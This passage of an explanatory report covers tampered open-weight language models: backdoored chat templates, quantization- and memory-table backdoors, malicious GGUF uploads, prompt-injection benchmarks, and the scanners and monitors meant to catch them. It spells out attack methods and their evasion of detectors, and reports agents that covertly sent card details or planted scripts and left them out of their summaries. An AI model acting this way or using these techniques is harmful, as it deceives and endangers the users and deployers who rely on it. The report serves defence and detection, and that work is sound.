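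In the second test, the hidden instruction was to include a certain web address. No model did so unless both the altered template and the trigger were present. With both, the address appeared in about 90% of answers when the instruction was for a visible link, 81% for a link inside a hidden comment, and 67% for an encoded link. The paper's headline figure of over 80% therefore holds for the first two variants but not the third.

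The researchers repeated the tests on four engines with three of the models, and success rates stayed within about 5% of the original results on average. This is expected, since every engine runs the template before the model starts. They also found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to attack this way, though they don't claim to have established the cause.

### Agents and the defences that missed the attack

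Tampering can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, using three models with 8 to 20 billion weights. The episodes covered the same four combinations as before, so only about a quarter were real attacks.

On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal succeeded in 68.9% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. In the other conditions, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the researchers attribute its lower rate to this format rather than to caution. In most failed attacks, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In every successful attack, its reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so a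 deployer who kept and read the reasoning might have noticed.

The second benchmark tested whether the agent would choose a malicious tool. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5% of triggered episodes, but also in 17.2% of clean ones. Mistral-8B did so in 83.0% of triggered episodes. The researchers tried three of the benchmark's prompt injection defences on Mistral-8B.

| Defence | Attack success rate, Mistral-8B |
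|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Reminder of the user's task after outside text | 82.0% |
| Delimiters that separate parts of the prompt | 78.7% |
| Added warning against injected instructions | 36.2% |

With the warning in place, Mistral-8B completed none of its ordinary tasks, even when it wasn't under attack, so the warning is less useful than it looks. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks outside text as data, had no measurable effect.

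These defences fail because they are meant to stop instructions in the material a model reads, whereas this instruction comes from the package, in the place reserved for the operator. The attacker also doesn't need to contact the victim again, because the victim's own request can trigger the instruction.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to an outside address in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase as usual. In five triggered trials, a coding agent added a malicious script to the web application it was building and did not mention the script in its summary. There were few trials, but the agent software was unmodified in both cases.

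The shopping agent's trigger was wording that appears on a checkout form, so the user did not have to type a special phrase. A template could similarly react to a phrase in an incoming e-mail and add a system message ordering the model to do whatever the e-mail asks. This would plant a weakness to prompt injection without any training, and the attacker could choose the actual command later. The experiments used fixed instructions, so this version has no measured success rate. For the small firm with the e-mail assistant, even proof that the weights were untouched would not show that the file is safe.

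The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face to test whether its scanners would flag them, then removed the files. They document the result for one file, a version of Phi-4. Its page showed a completed scan with no warnings. The scanners look for known malware and for files that run code when opened, but an altered template is plain text containing ordinary template commands.

### Weights that pass a partial check

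Some attacks do change the weights but avoid the particular check that a careful user is likely to make. One group of them exploits compression. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.02, weights of 0.137 and 0.143 both became 0.14. In fact every value between 0.13 and 0.15 does, which gives an attacker room to change the original model without changing its compressed copy. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe the method in three stages:

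1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave and calculates its compressed version.
2. For each weight w, the attacker works out the lowest value l and the highest value u that still give the same compressed number.
3. The attacker trains the model again on clean data, but after every adjustment moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

The third stage follows the rule

w ← clip(w − η∇L, l, u)

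where L is the error on the clean data, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows, η is the size of the step and clip forces the result into the range from l to u. The finished model behaves well at full precision, yet anyone who compresses it with the expected method gets the misbehaving version back.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated the idea with a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after compression to 8 bits. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF compression, which is more complicated, and tested it on three models and nine GGUF compression types. The full-precision and compressed models differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code and by 85.0 points in how often they inserted content chosen by the attacker.

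Dardini and colleagues built translation models that swapped friend and foe in military messages. They measured no swaps at full precision and a swap rate of up to 85% after compression, although the messages were synthetic, which may have made the behaviour easier to teach. When the models were compressed with a method other than the intended one, the attack's success varied with the method and the model, so the attack is less reliable if the attacker can't predict how users will compress the model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a variant meant to avoid this problem. The attacker publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust, and doesn't need to know how they will compress it.

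Neither *Mind the Gap* nor the translation study tried to plant obedience to injected instructions, but both bear on how a firm should test a model. A firm is exposed to this particular gap if it relies on tests of the original model instead of testing the exact compressed file it will run. An honest modifier could also cause harm this way. Whoever ran the unknown account in the small firm's case might have compressed a model that worked perfectly and unknowingly passed on a fault.

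A newer attack avoids a different check. Some recent models include a memory table, a large store of learned values. The model uses the last few tokens to look up values in the table, then blends them into its calculation. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a backdoor by changing only this memory system's weights. In a very small test model, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated on 0.1% of inputs without it.

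The BadEngram attack changed 0.019% of the weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model. With the trigger present, the model complied with harmful requests in 47.8% of cases on one benchmark and 64.0% on another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero. Because it changes learned weights, BadEngram is closer to the training attacks than to an altered template. Comparing the complete file with the publisher's original would reveal the changes, but comparing only the main network would not.

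### Tampered files in circulation

For a while, altered templates seemed to exist only in research. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF files for the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026. He grouped the duplicates, inspected roughly 50 distinct templates and concluded that this kind of poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited". Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, so his grouping may have caused him to miss some.

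The first reported attacks of this kind came in November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described a scan, published by the security project Malspark, of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), a summary of that report, the scan covered 572,184 chat templates. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, all advertised as "uncensored" or with refusals removed.

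| Account | Models and downloads by 27 November | What the uploader changed | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 models, 1,946 downloads | Added a Windows trojan to the end of the file, then altered the template | The user runs a command that appears in the model's answers |
| timdedid | 3 identical models, 482 downloads | Altered the template | An agent with command-line access obeys a hidden instruction |

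The Mir2k files worked normally because engines read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists and ignore anything after the weights. Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November the account replaced these with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. People who downloaded the files before 26 November have the trojan on their disks but not the template containing the instruction.

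When a question started in a very common way, the timdedid template inserted a false system message that directed the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. For the attack to work, the model, which had under 2 billion weights, also had to obey the message, and the agent had to have permission to run commands.

The headline's "2400+ victims" overstates the evidence. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody has established how many computers the trojan infected. The download count later rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the files, according to 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

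The analysis of the files is also one researcher's work, which ThreatRoundup and HK01 retell without adding evidence. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI website, offers a partial check. On 29 November, KIberblick confirmed through Hugging Face's programming interface that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. It also found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama's download site, with a digital fingerprint that matched the one Düzgün had published. The match confirms that the file was in circulation, but KIberblick did not download it or analyse its contents.

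Other cases of tampering on Hugging Face involved conventional malware. heise online's *Hugging Face* described manipulated models that gave attackers remote access to the computers that loaded them. In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* described a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a script that installed a password-stealing program. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and reached the top of the site's trending list, though someone had probably inflated the figures. Researchers investigating it found six more repositories with a similar script, several of them named as GGUF versions of popular models.

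These findings are consistent with Semgrep's statement in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Düzgün's five models were little-used copies from obscure accounts, and the tampering was in the templates and in data attached to the files. The scan could not have detected weaknesses trained into the weights, so it doesn't show how common they are. Its count of tampered templates is also a minimum, because an attacker can disguise a template's conditions well enough to escape an automatic search.

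In January, Hodgkinson found no malicious templates among repackaged copies like the small firm's, but in November Düzgün found five. The surveys differed too much in size and method to show a trend, but an altered template is no longer a purely theoretical risk for anyone who downloads a GGUF file modified by someone unknown.

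## Telling a planted weakness from an ordinary one

When a model obeys an instruction hidden in an e-mail, that is weak evidence on its own that someone built it to do so. Attackers have made ordinary models from every major developer obey such instructions, and success rates vary so widely that even a high rate can have an innocent explanation. Comparing a copy with the original it supposedly came from provides better evidence, but it can't reveal a secret trigger or anyone's intentions.

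### How often ordinary models give in

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection and published the results in March 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. The models worked as agents that handled e-mail, shopped, edited code or operated web pages. A participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a marketing e-mail. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its reply to the user.

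Participants broke every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The four open-weight models were Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL and SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. The rate for Kimi K2 was 4.8%, and participants broke DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario they could try on it.

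The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 30% on Kimi K2, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Open-weight models were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models, but a closed model had the highest attack success rate in the competition itself.

These figures do not measure how often an injected e-mail would succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. The count also includes their trial runs. But the condition about the reply lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the condition.

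Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to model family and training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a difficult science exam, yet one was almost twice as easy to attack as the other. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the paper's co-authors include staff from several companies whose models were tested, but participants did not know which model they were attacking. Dziemian (2026) announced in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the competition would be repeated every quarter, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no second-round results as of August 2026.

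### The US government's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on login details.

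*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one pair of rates from the evaluation, which a ratio alone doesn't show. The older DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, and the US models did so in 4%.

CAISI had explained its general approach in January 2025. Its testers give an agent a legitimate task, hide a malicious one in the data it reads and check whether the agent carries out the malicious task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the result depends on the attack. Against an earlier Claude model, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used during development. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate on a set of five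 malicious tasks, from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers made a similar effort.

The best-known objections come from Eric Hartford, who publishes "uncensored" models and calls the evaluation a political attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complains that outsiders can't reproduce its private benchmarks and that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Both complaints have some merit, although CAISI did include one open-weight American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The announcement is also not purely technical, since it quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

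Hartford also points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors, and he attributes DeepSeek's weak refusals of harmful requests to its smaller spending on safety training. The same explanation could apply to its vulnerability to hijacking. He advises users to run the weights locally and watch for network traffic, but this check is less useful for detecting a planted weakness to prompt injection. It can reveal a program that contacts a server by itself, but an agent that obeys instructions injected in an e-mail sends data through the tools its deployer connected, and only once such an e-mail arrives.

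A later evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), weakens any simple link between a model's country of origin and its resistance to prompt injection. It covers an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, hidden in e-mails, calendar events and documents, and used separate practice cases to choose the best one for each model and task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these attacks better than the other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one type of hiding place.

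Some of the gap between the open-weight models and the American models may also come from software outside the model. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any, which matches how people would normally use them. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but reported only its capability and cost.

### Why a high rate does not show intent

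NIST's announcement doesn't accuse DeepSeek of planting the weakness, and the figures would not support such an accusation. Bayes' rule shows why. It gives the odds that someone planted a weakness after a test has found a high rate:

odds after the test = odds before × P(high rate | planted) / P(high rate | not planted)

The fraction compares how often a high rate occurs in models with and without a planted weakness. If high rates are common in both groups, the fraction is close to 1 and the test barely changes the odds.

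Weaknesses to prompt injection are common in models that nobody tampered with, because publishers have to add resistance to it. *SecFid*, a comparison of prompt injection defences, gives Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a security score of 47.8% without a defence. Two Llama models trained with SecAlign, the defence described earlier, scored 99.3%. An undefended model can therefore do very badly just because nobody trained it against such attacks.

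Publishers may also have an innocent reason to skip that training. *SecFid* also measures fidelity, or how well a model still uses the harmless content of outside text. The undefended Llama scored 96.5%, but the SecAlign models scored only 71.0% to 73.9%. A publisher who wants a model that makes good use of documents might accept more risk from injection.

Comparing the vulnerability scores of unrelated models can even lead someone to suspect the wrong one. In the PoisonedAlign experiment, the clean Falcon model scored 0.40 on the main measure of vulnerability, slightly higher than the deliberately poisoned Llama-2, which scored 0.39.

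### Four explanations and the evidence for each

A high rate can have at least four causes. Someone may have planted the weakness, or a publisher may have trained the model on data that an outsider poisoned. A modifier may have fine-tuned the model for another purpose and damaged its resistance. Or the model may never have had much resistance.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
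|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planting | Training examples that reward obedience to injected text, along with messages or payments that show their purpose | A harmless training process that reproduces the same weakness |
| Inherited poisoned data | Such examples in an outside dataset, and the same weakness in other models that share it | The weakness remains after retraining without that dataset |
| Damage from later fine-tuning | The parent resists, and repeating the modifier's training on verified clean data causes a similar drop | The repeated training leaves resistance intact |
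| No hardening | The parent is equally weak, and its publisher never trained it against injection | The parent resists the same attacks well |

Most of this evidence is not in the model file, so an investigator would need the training data, intermediate versions of the model or the modifier's correspondence. Repeating the training requires the original examples and settings, which modifiers rarely publish. The explanations can also overlap, since a model that nobody hardened might later be trained on poisoned examples.

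A planted weakness is especially hard to tell from one inherited through poisoning, because both can result in identical weights. The difference is what the company that trained the model knew.

A planted weakness is easier to identify in a chat template, which people can read, than in altered weights, which contain no readable instructions. When a template contains an instruction for an agent to download and run a stranger's script, as one of the malicious files on Hugging Face did, that instruction is strong evidence of intent.

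### Comparing a copy with its parent

The most useful practical test compares the suspect copy with the model listed as its parent. The two share an architecture and most of the copy's training, so a difference between them probably arose after the parent's release. The test requires the correct parent, and the one listed on the download page may be wrong.

For the small firm with the e-mail assistant, the comparison would work as follows:

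1. The firm downloads the original weights from the publisher and compresses them itself with the same method as the copy. Both models then have a similar loss of precision.
2. It runs both models with the same engine, system prompt, tools and settings, and with the publisher's chat template.
3. It gives both models the same e-mails, some harmless and some with injected instructions. The tools are connected to a dummy mailbox.
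4. It records whether each model carried out the injected instruction and whether it completed the user's task.
5. It repeats the test with the copy's own template.

The user's task matters because a model can appear secure by ignoring all outside text. In *SecFid*'s agent tests, the defended models scored 94% to 100% on security but 32% to 73% on fidelity.

Swapping the templates separates two places where the weakness could be.

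| | Publisher's template | Copy's template |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's weights | Baseline | A higher rate points to the template |
| Copy's weights | A higher rate points to the weights | The combination the firm would actually run |

If all four combinations give about the same rate, the modifier probably didn't add a general weakness, though the parent may still be too weak for the job or carry a planted weakness of its own. If the copy's weights give a clearly higher rate, a change made between the publisher's release and the download raised it. Accidental damage is a plausible explanation if the page lists fine-tuning as well as compression, but if it lists only compression, the gap still needs to be explained. Either way, the firm can reject the file without knowing anyone's motive.

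The attacks must suit both models equally. If the firm spends a week refining attacks on the copy and then tries them once on the parent, the copy will look worse even if the two are equally vulnerable. The firm can avoid this by using a fixed set of attacks that it chose before seeing any results, or by following CAISI's approach and testing each model with the attack that worked best on it in separate practice cases.

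### How many trials the comparison needs

Small samples produce differences by chance. A standard formula gives the approximate number of trials n needed for each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference between two equal models. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

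As an illustration, take 0.39 and 0.66, the scores of the clean and poisoned Llama-3 in the PoisonedAlign experiment, and treat them as success rates. The formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.238 + 0.224) / 0.27² ≈ 50

so the firm could detect a change of this size with about 50 trials per model, perhaps an afternoon's work.

If the rates are instead 0.5% and 1%, like those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the competition, the formula gives about 4,700 trials per model. In that many trials, the firm should expect only about 24 successful attacks on one model and 47 on the other. Doubling a low rate could matter to a business that processes thousands of messages a day, but a small firm is unlikely to detect the difference.

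Stronger attacks can let the test use fewer trials, because a given change in a model's resistance may then produce a larger gap between the attack success rates. But if an attack succeeds every time on the parent, the copy can't do any worse, so the best attacks work on the parent only some of the time.

The formula also assumes independent trials. A hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial than to a hundred, because if one version works on a model, the others often will too. In the Gray Swan competition, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation accounted for 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A useful test set therefore needs a variety of tricks and tasks, not just many messages.

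### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if few files are bad. The following numbers are again an illustration. Hugging Face held about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, and the Malspark scan found five malicious ones. Suppose those are the only bad ones, and a test catches 90% of bad models but also flags 5% of good ones. If someone tested all 180,000, the test would flag 4 or 5 bad models and about 9,000 good ones. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

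odds after an alarm = (5 / 179,995) × (0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 1 / 2,000

A flagged model would therefore have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being bad. With 225,000 repositories and the same five bad ones, the chance would be about 1 in 2,500.

The five known cases are a lower bound, and they involve only altered templates. Nobody has counted models with planted weaknesses in their weights. If one model in 1,000 had such a weakness, a model flagged by the same test would have about a 1 in 57 chance of having one, which is far higher but still not enough to accuse anyone.

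The starting odds that a weakness was planted are also higher for an "uncensored" model from an obscure account, like the five in the scan, than for the average GGUF file, though nobody has measured how much higher. A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two sets of injected e-mails would both flag a model that was never hardened against prompt injection, so agreement between them is weak evidence of planting.

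### Why the comparison misses a secret trigger

A comparison of success rates works for a general weakness, but it can easily miss a backdoor. Suppose a share q of the test messages contains the trigger. The measured rate is then

(1 − q) × ordinary rate + q × triggered rate

If none of the messages contains the trigger, q is zero and the triggered rate does not affect the result. Adding more messages without the trigger does not help. In a phishing test without the trigger, the backdoored models that Chen and colleagues built would even have looked safer after SecAlign training than an unhardened parent.

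A test is unlikely to include a planted trigger by chance. If a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary message in a million, a test with 4,700 messages has less than a 0.5% chance of including it. Even if one message did contain the phrase, one extra successful attack would hardly change the overall success rate. The tester would have to notice that particular attack and repeat it with small changes to the wording. An attacker can also choose a condition that no message in the test could meet, such as a future date.

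The same limit applies to Gray Swan's and CAISI's results. A low attack success rate shows that a model resisted the attacks people tried on it, but those people weren't looking for a phrase known only to whoever planted the weakness.

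## Scanning a model for hidden tampering

Researchers have built tools that search a model for signs of a secret trigger, because comparing a copy with its parent can't expose one. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger or the output it produces. Others measure how responses shift on suspicious inputs, inspect the weights and internal activity, or check the model's actions while it runs. All four approaches have caught backdoors that researchers planted as tests. They are much less effective on a model deliberately made more vulnerable to prompt injection in general, because it has no secret phrase or fixed response to find.

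### Reconstructing a trigger or its output

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that relies on memorisation. A backdoored model tends to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner, which the researchers built at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers from its chat template and records what the model writes next. The output often includes fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger.
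2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in these fragments.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like a trigger.

The third step looks for two reactions. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens are processed almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The other is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

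H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token almost certain, H is close to zero.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft reports that part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses.

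Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors, and describes it as effective with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Matsuoka notes that when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies between requests, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. He adds that it may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to respond only to the exact trigger.

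The triggered weakness that Chen and colleagues built would probably be one of the harder cases, because the response depends on whatever instruction the attacker injects. Microsoft's announcement mentions no test on this kind of backdoor.

An outside test suggests that the first step also has limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test covered only random sampling, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a model leaks less about its backdoor when the trigger is a manner of speaking instead of a fixed phrase.

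Attackers have many such triggers to choose from. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered over a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), Wei, Fan and colleagues used writing style as the trigger in a scenario much like the small firm's. A provider releases a backdoored model, a company uses it to process incoming e-mails, and the attacker sends a message that contains sentences in a biblical style. The model then adds a web address to its summary or draft reply. This style activated the backdoor in at least 97% of cases in every model tested, while at most 2.5% of ordinary inputs did. The trigger easily evaded filters that look for improbable text.

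Another tool, BAIT, searches for a backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It tries different first tokens for a response, looks at what the model generates after each, and checks whether the same sequence appears across varied harmless prompts. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if the score is above 0.90.

Shao and colleagues ran BAIT on Llama-3 models trained with and without PoisonedAlign's examples, which teach a model to drop its task when later text announces a new one. After preference training, the clean model scored 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.9457 and 0.9458. BAIT would therefore have flagged all four models, including the two clean ones. PoisonedAlign teaches no fixed response for BAIT to find, because the output depends on what the injected instruction requests. It also has no fixed trigger, since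 many wordings can announce a new task.

### A backdoor that waits for customisation

Reconstruction also failed on a backdoor with a fixed trigger and target. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers that users adapt through prompt learning. Here, a prompt is a border of pixels that the user's software learns and adds around every image, while the model's weights stay the same. The backdoor needs both a learned border and a small white square in the image. With both, an adapted ResNet50 model put 98.66% of images from a standard test set into the attacker's chosen class. Without the border, the square had no measurable effect.

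The researchers tried six defences, three of which are detectors. They ran the detectors on six backdoored models, two for each of three architectures:

- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and raises an alarm if its anomaly score exceeds 2. The six models scored between 1.03 and 1.45.
- ABS stimulates individual neurons to find ones that a trigger might control. It passed all six models.
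- MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models from 400 examples, half of them clean. Nearly all of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but at most 40% flagged any of the other four.

The backdoor being dormant does not fully explain these failures, although Yang and colleagues and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* both attribute them to it. The researchers ran all three detectors on adapted models, in which the white square alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Scanning a model again after customising it makes sense, but it would have missed most of the backdoors in this experiment. The experiment covered only image models, and Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack outside the laboratory.

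### Watching how responses shift

BEAT checks each input as it arrives. It joins the input to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and measures how much the model's response changes. An input with a trigger that disables refusals should cause a large change. Shao and colleagues tested whether BEAT would react the same way to prompt injections.

They report the AUROC, which measures how well a detector's scores separate two groups:

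AUROC = P(score of a triggered input > score of a clean input)

Both inputs are drawn at random, and ties count as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score clean inputs higher. The table shows the results for Llama-3 with one of the two sets of harmful requests.

| Text before the injected instruction | Poisoned in preference training | Poisoned in supervised fine-tuning | Original model |
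|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A line break | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| A false claim that the task is complete | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The last three combined | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The best and worst results, 0.99 and 0.35, come from different models as well as different injection styles. The 0.93 for the original, unpoisoned model matters more. BEAT reacts to the wording of the combined attack whether or not someone has tampered with the model, so it may help block some injected messages, but an alarm is only weak evidence of tampering.

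BEAT is unreliable even as a filter. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 98% of the combined attacks on the model poisoned in preference training but only 25% of those on the fine-tuned one. On the fine-tuned model, it caught none of the attacks that had no text before the instruction.

A different test gives the model ordinary prompts but makes its choice of words more random. A setting called temperature, T, controls this:

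pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, so the model more often picks tokens it would normally avoid. Pallakonda and colleagues used this on models with the SilentCall backdoor, which uploads a user's credentials once a certain year arrives. Without the trigger, the backdoored models issued the malicious command for at most 0.6% of requests at zero temperature, but for 2% to 4% at a temperature of 2. A comparison model trained only on clean examples never issued it in 12,000 trials.

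If the command appears in 2% of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 samples is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so the test is practical for a deployer. Recognising the command is harder, because the researchers searched for text they had planted themselves, and a deployer wouldn't know what text to search for. The test also doesn't suit a general weakness to prompt injection, because a model with that weakness has no particular command to leak.

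Ordinary safety benchmarks did not reveal the tampering. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the poisoned 8-billion-weight SilentCall model scored 55.6 and its clean counterpart 55.3.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Anyone who fine-tunes a model changes its weights, so an inspector has to distinguish suspicious changes from ordinary ones. Pallakonda and colleagues did this by training a clean counterpart with the same method and the same conversations, but without the poisoned versions. For each table of weights in the model, they compared the distribution of values with that in the base model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

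D = maxₓ |F(x) − F₀(x)|

F(x) is the share of weights at or below x in the fine-tuned model, and F₀(x) is the same share in the base model. They then took the largest D in each model.

| Model | Clean counterpart | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model changed more than the clean one in both cases. But the clean 8-billion-weight model changed about four times as much as the poisoned 4-billion-weight model, so no single threshold would work for both. The inspector also needs to know the modifier's training method to build a proper counterpart, and that method is usually unpublished. The researchers did not test how closely the inspector's method must match it.

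The weights may also reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by signs that fine-tuning changed how the model handles them. In a test against attackers who moved these signs deeper into the network, one version of the method recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases, and an improved version recovered it in all 12. However, the triggers were fixed phrases, and in 11 of the paper's 23 designs the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Chen and colleagues needed it in at most 2% of theirs.

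Other methods examine the numbers a model computes while it answers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned factor and adds the results into a single score. According to Matsuoka, such probes detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when the probe's training examples did not contain the trigger. Probes may work less well on another family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

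*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks more closely at how the trigger works. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights to switch from English to French or German after certain phrases, then broke down their internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. An inspector who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore can't assume that removing it will disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, whereas a deployer would not.

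### Monitoring actions at run time

A monitor can stop a harmful action without establishing why the model attempted it. Pallakonda and colleagues built one with two stages. A small classifier checks every command the agent issues and labels it safe, suspicious or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and judges whether the user's request justified it. They tested the monitor on 10,007 commands from the conversations used to train the SilentCall models.

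| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

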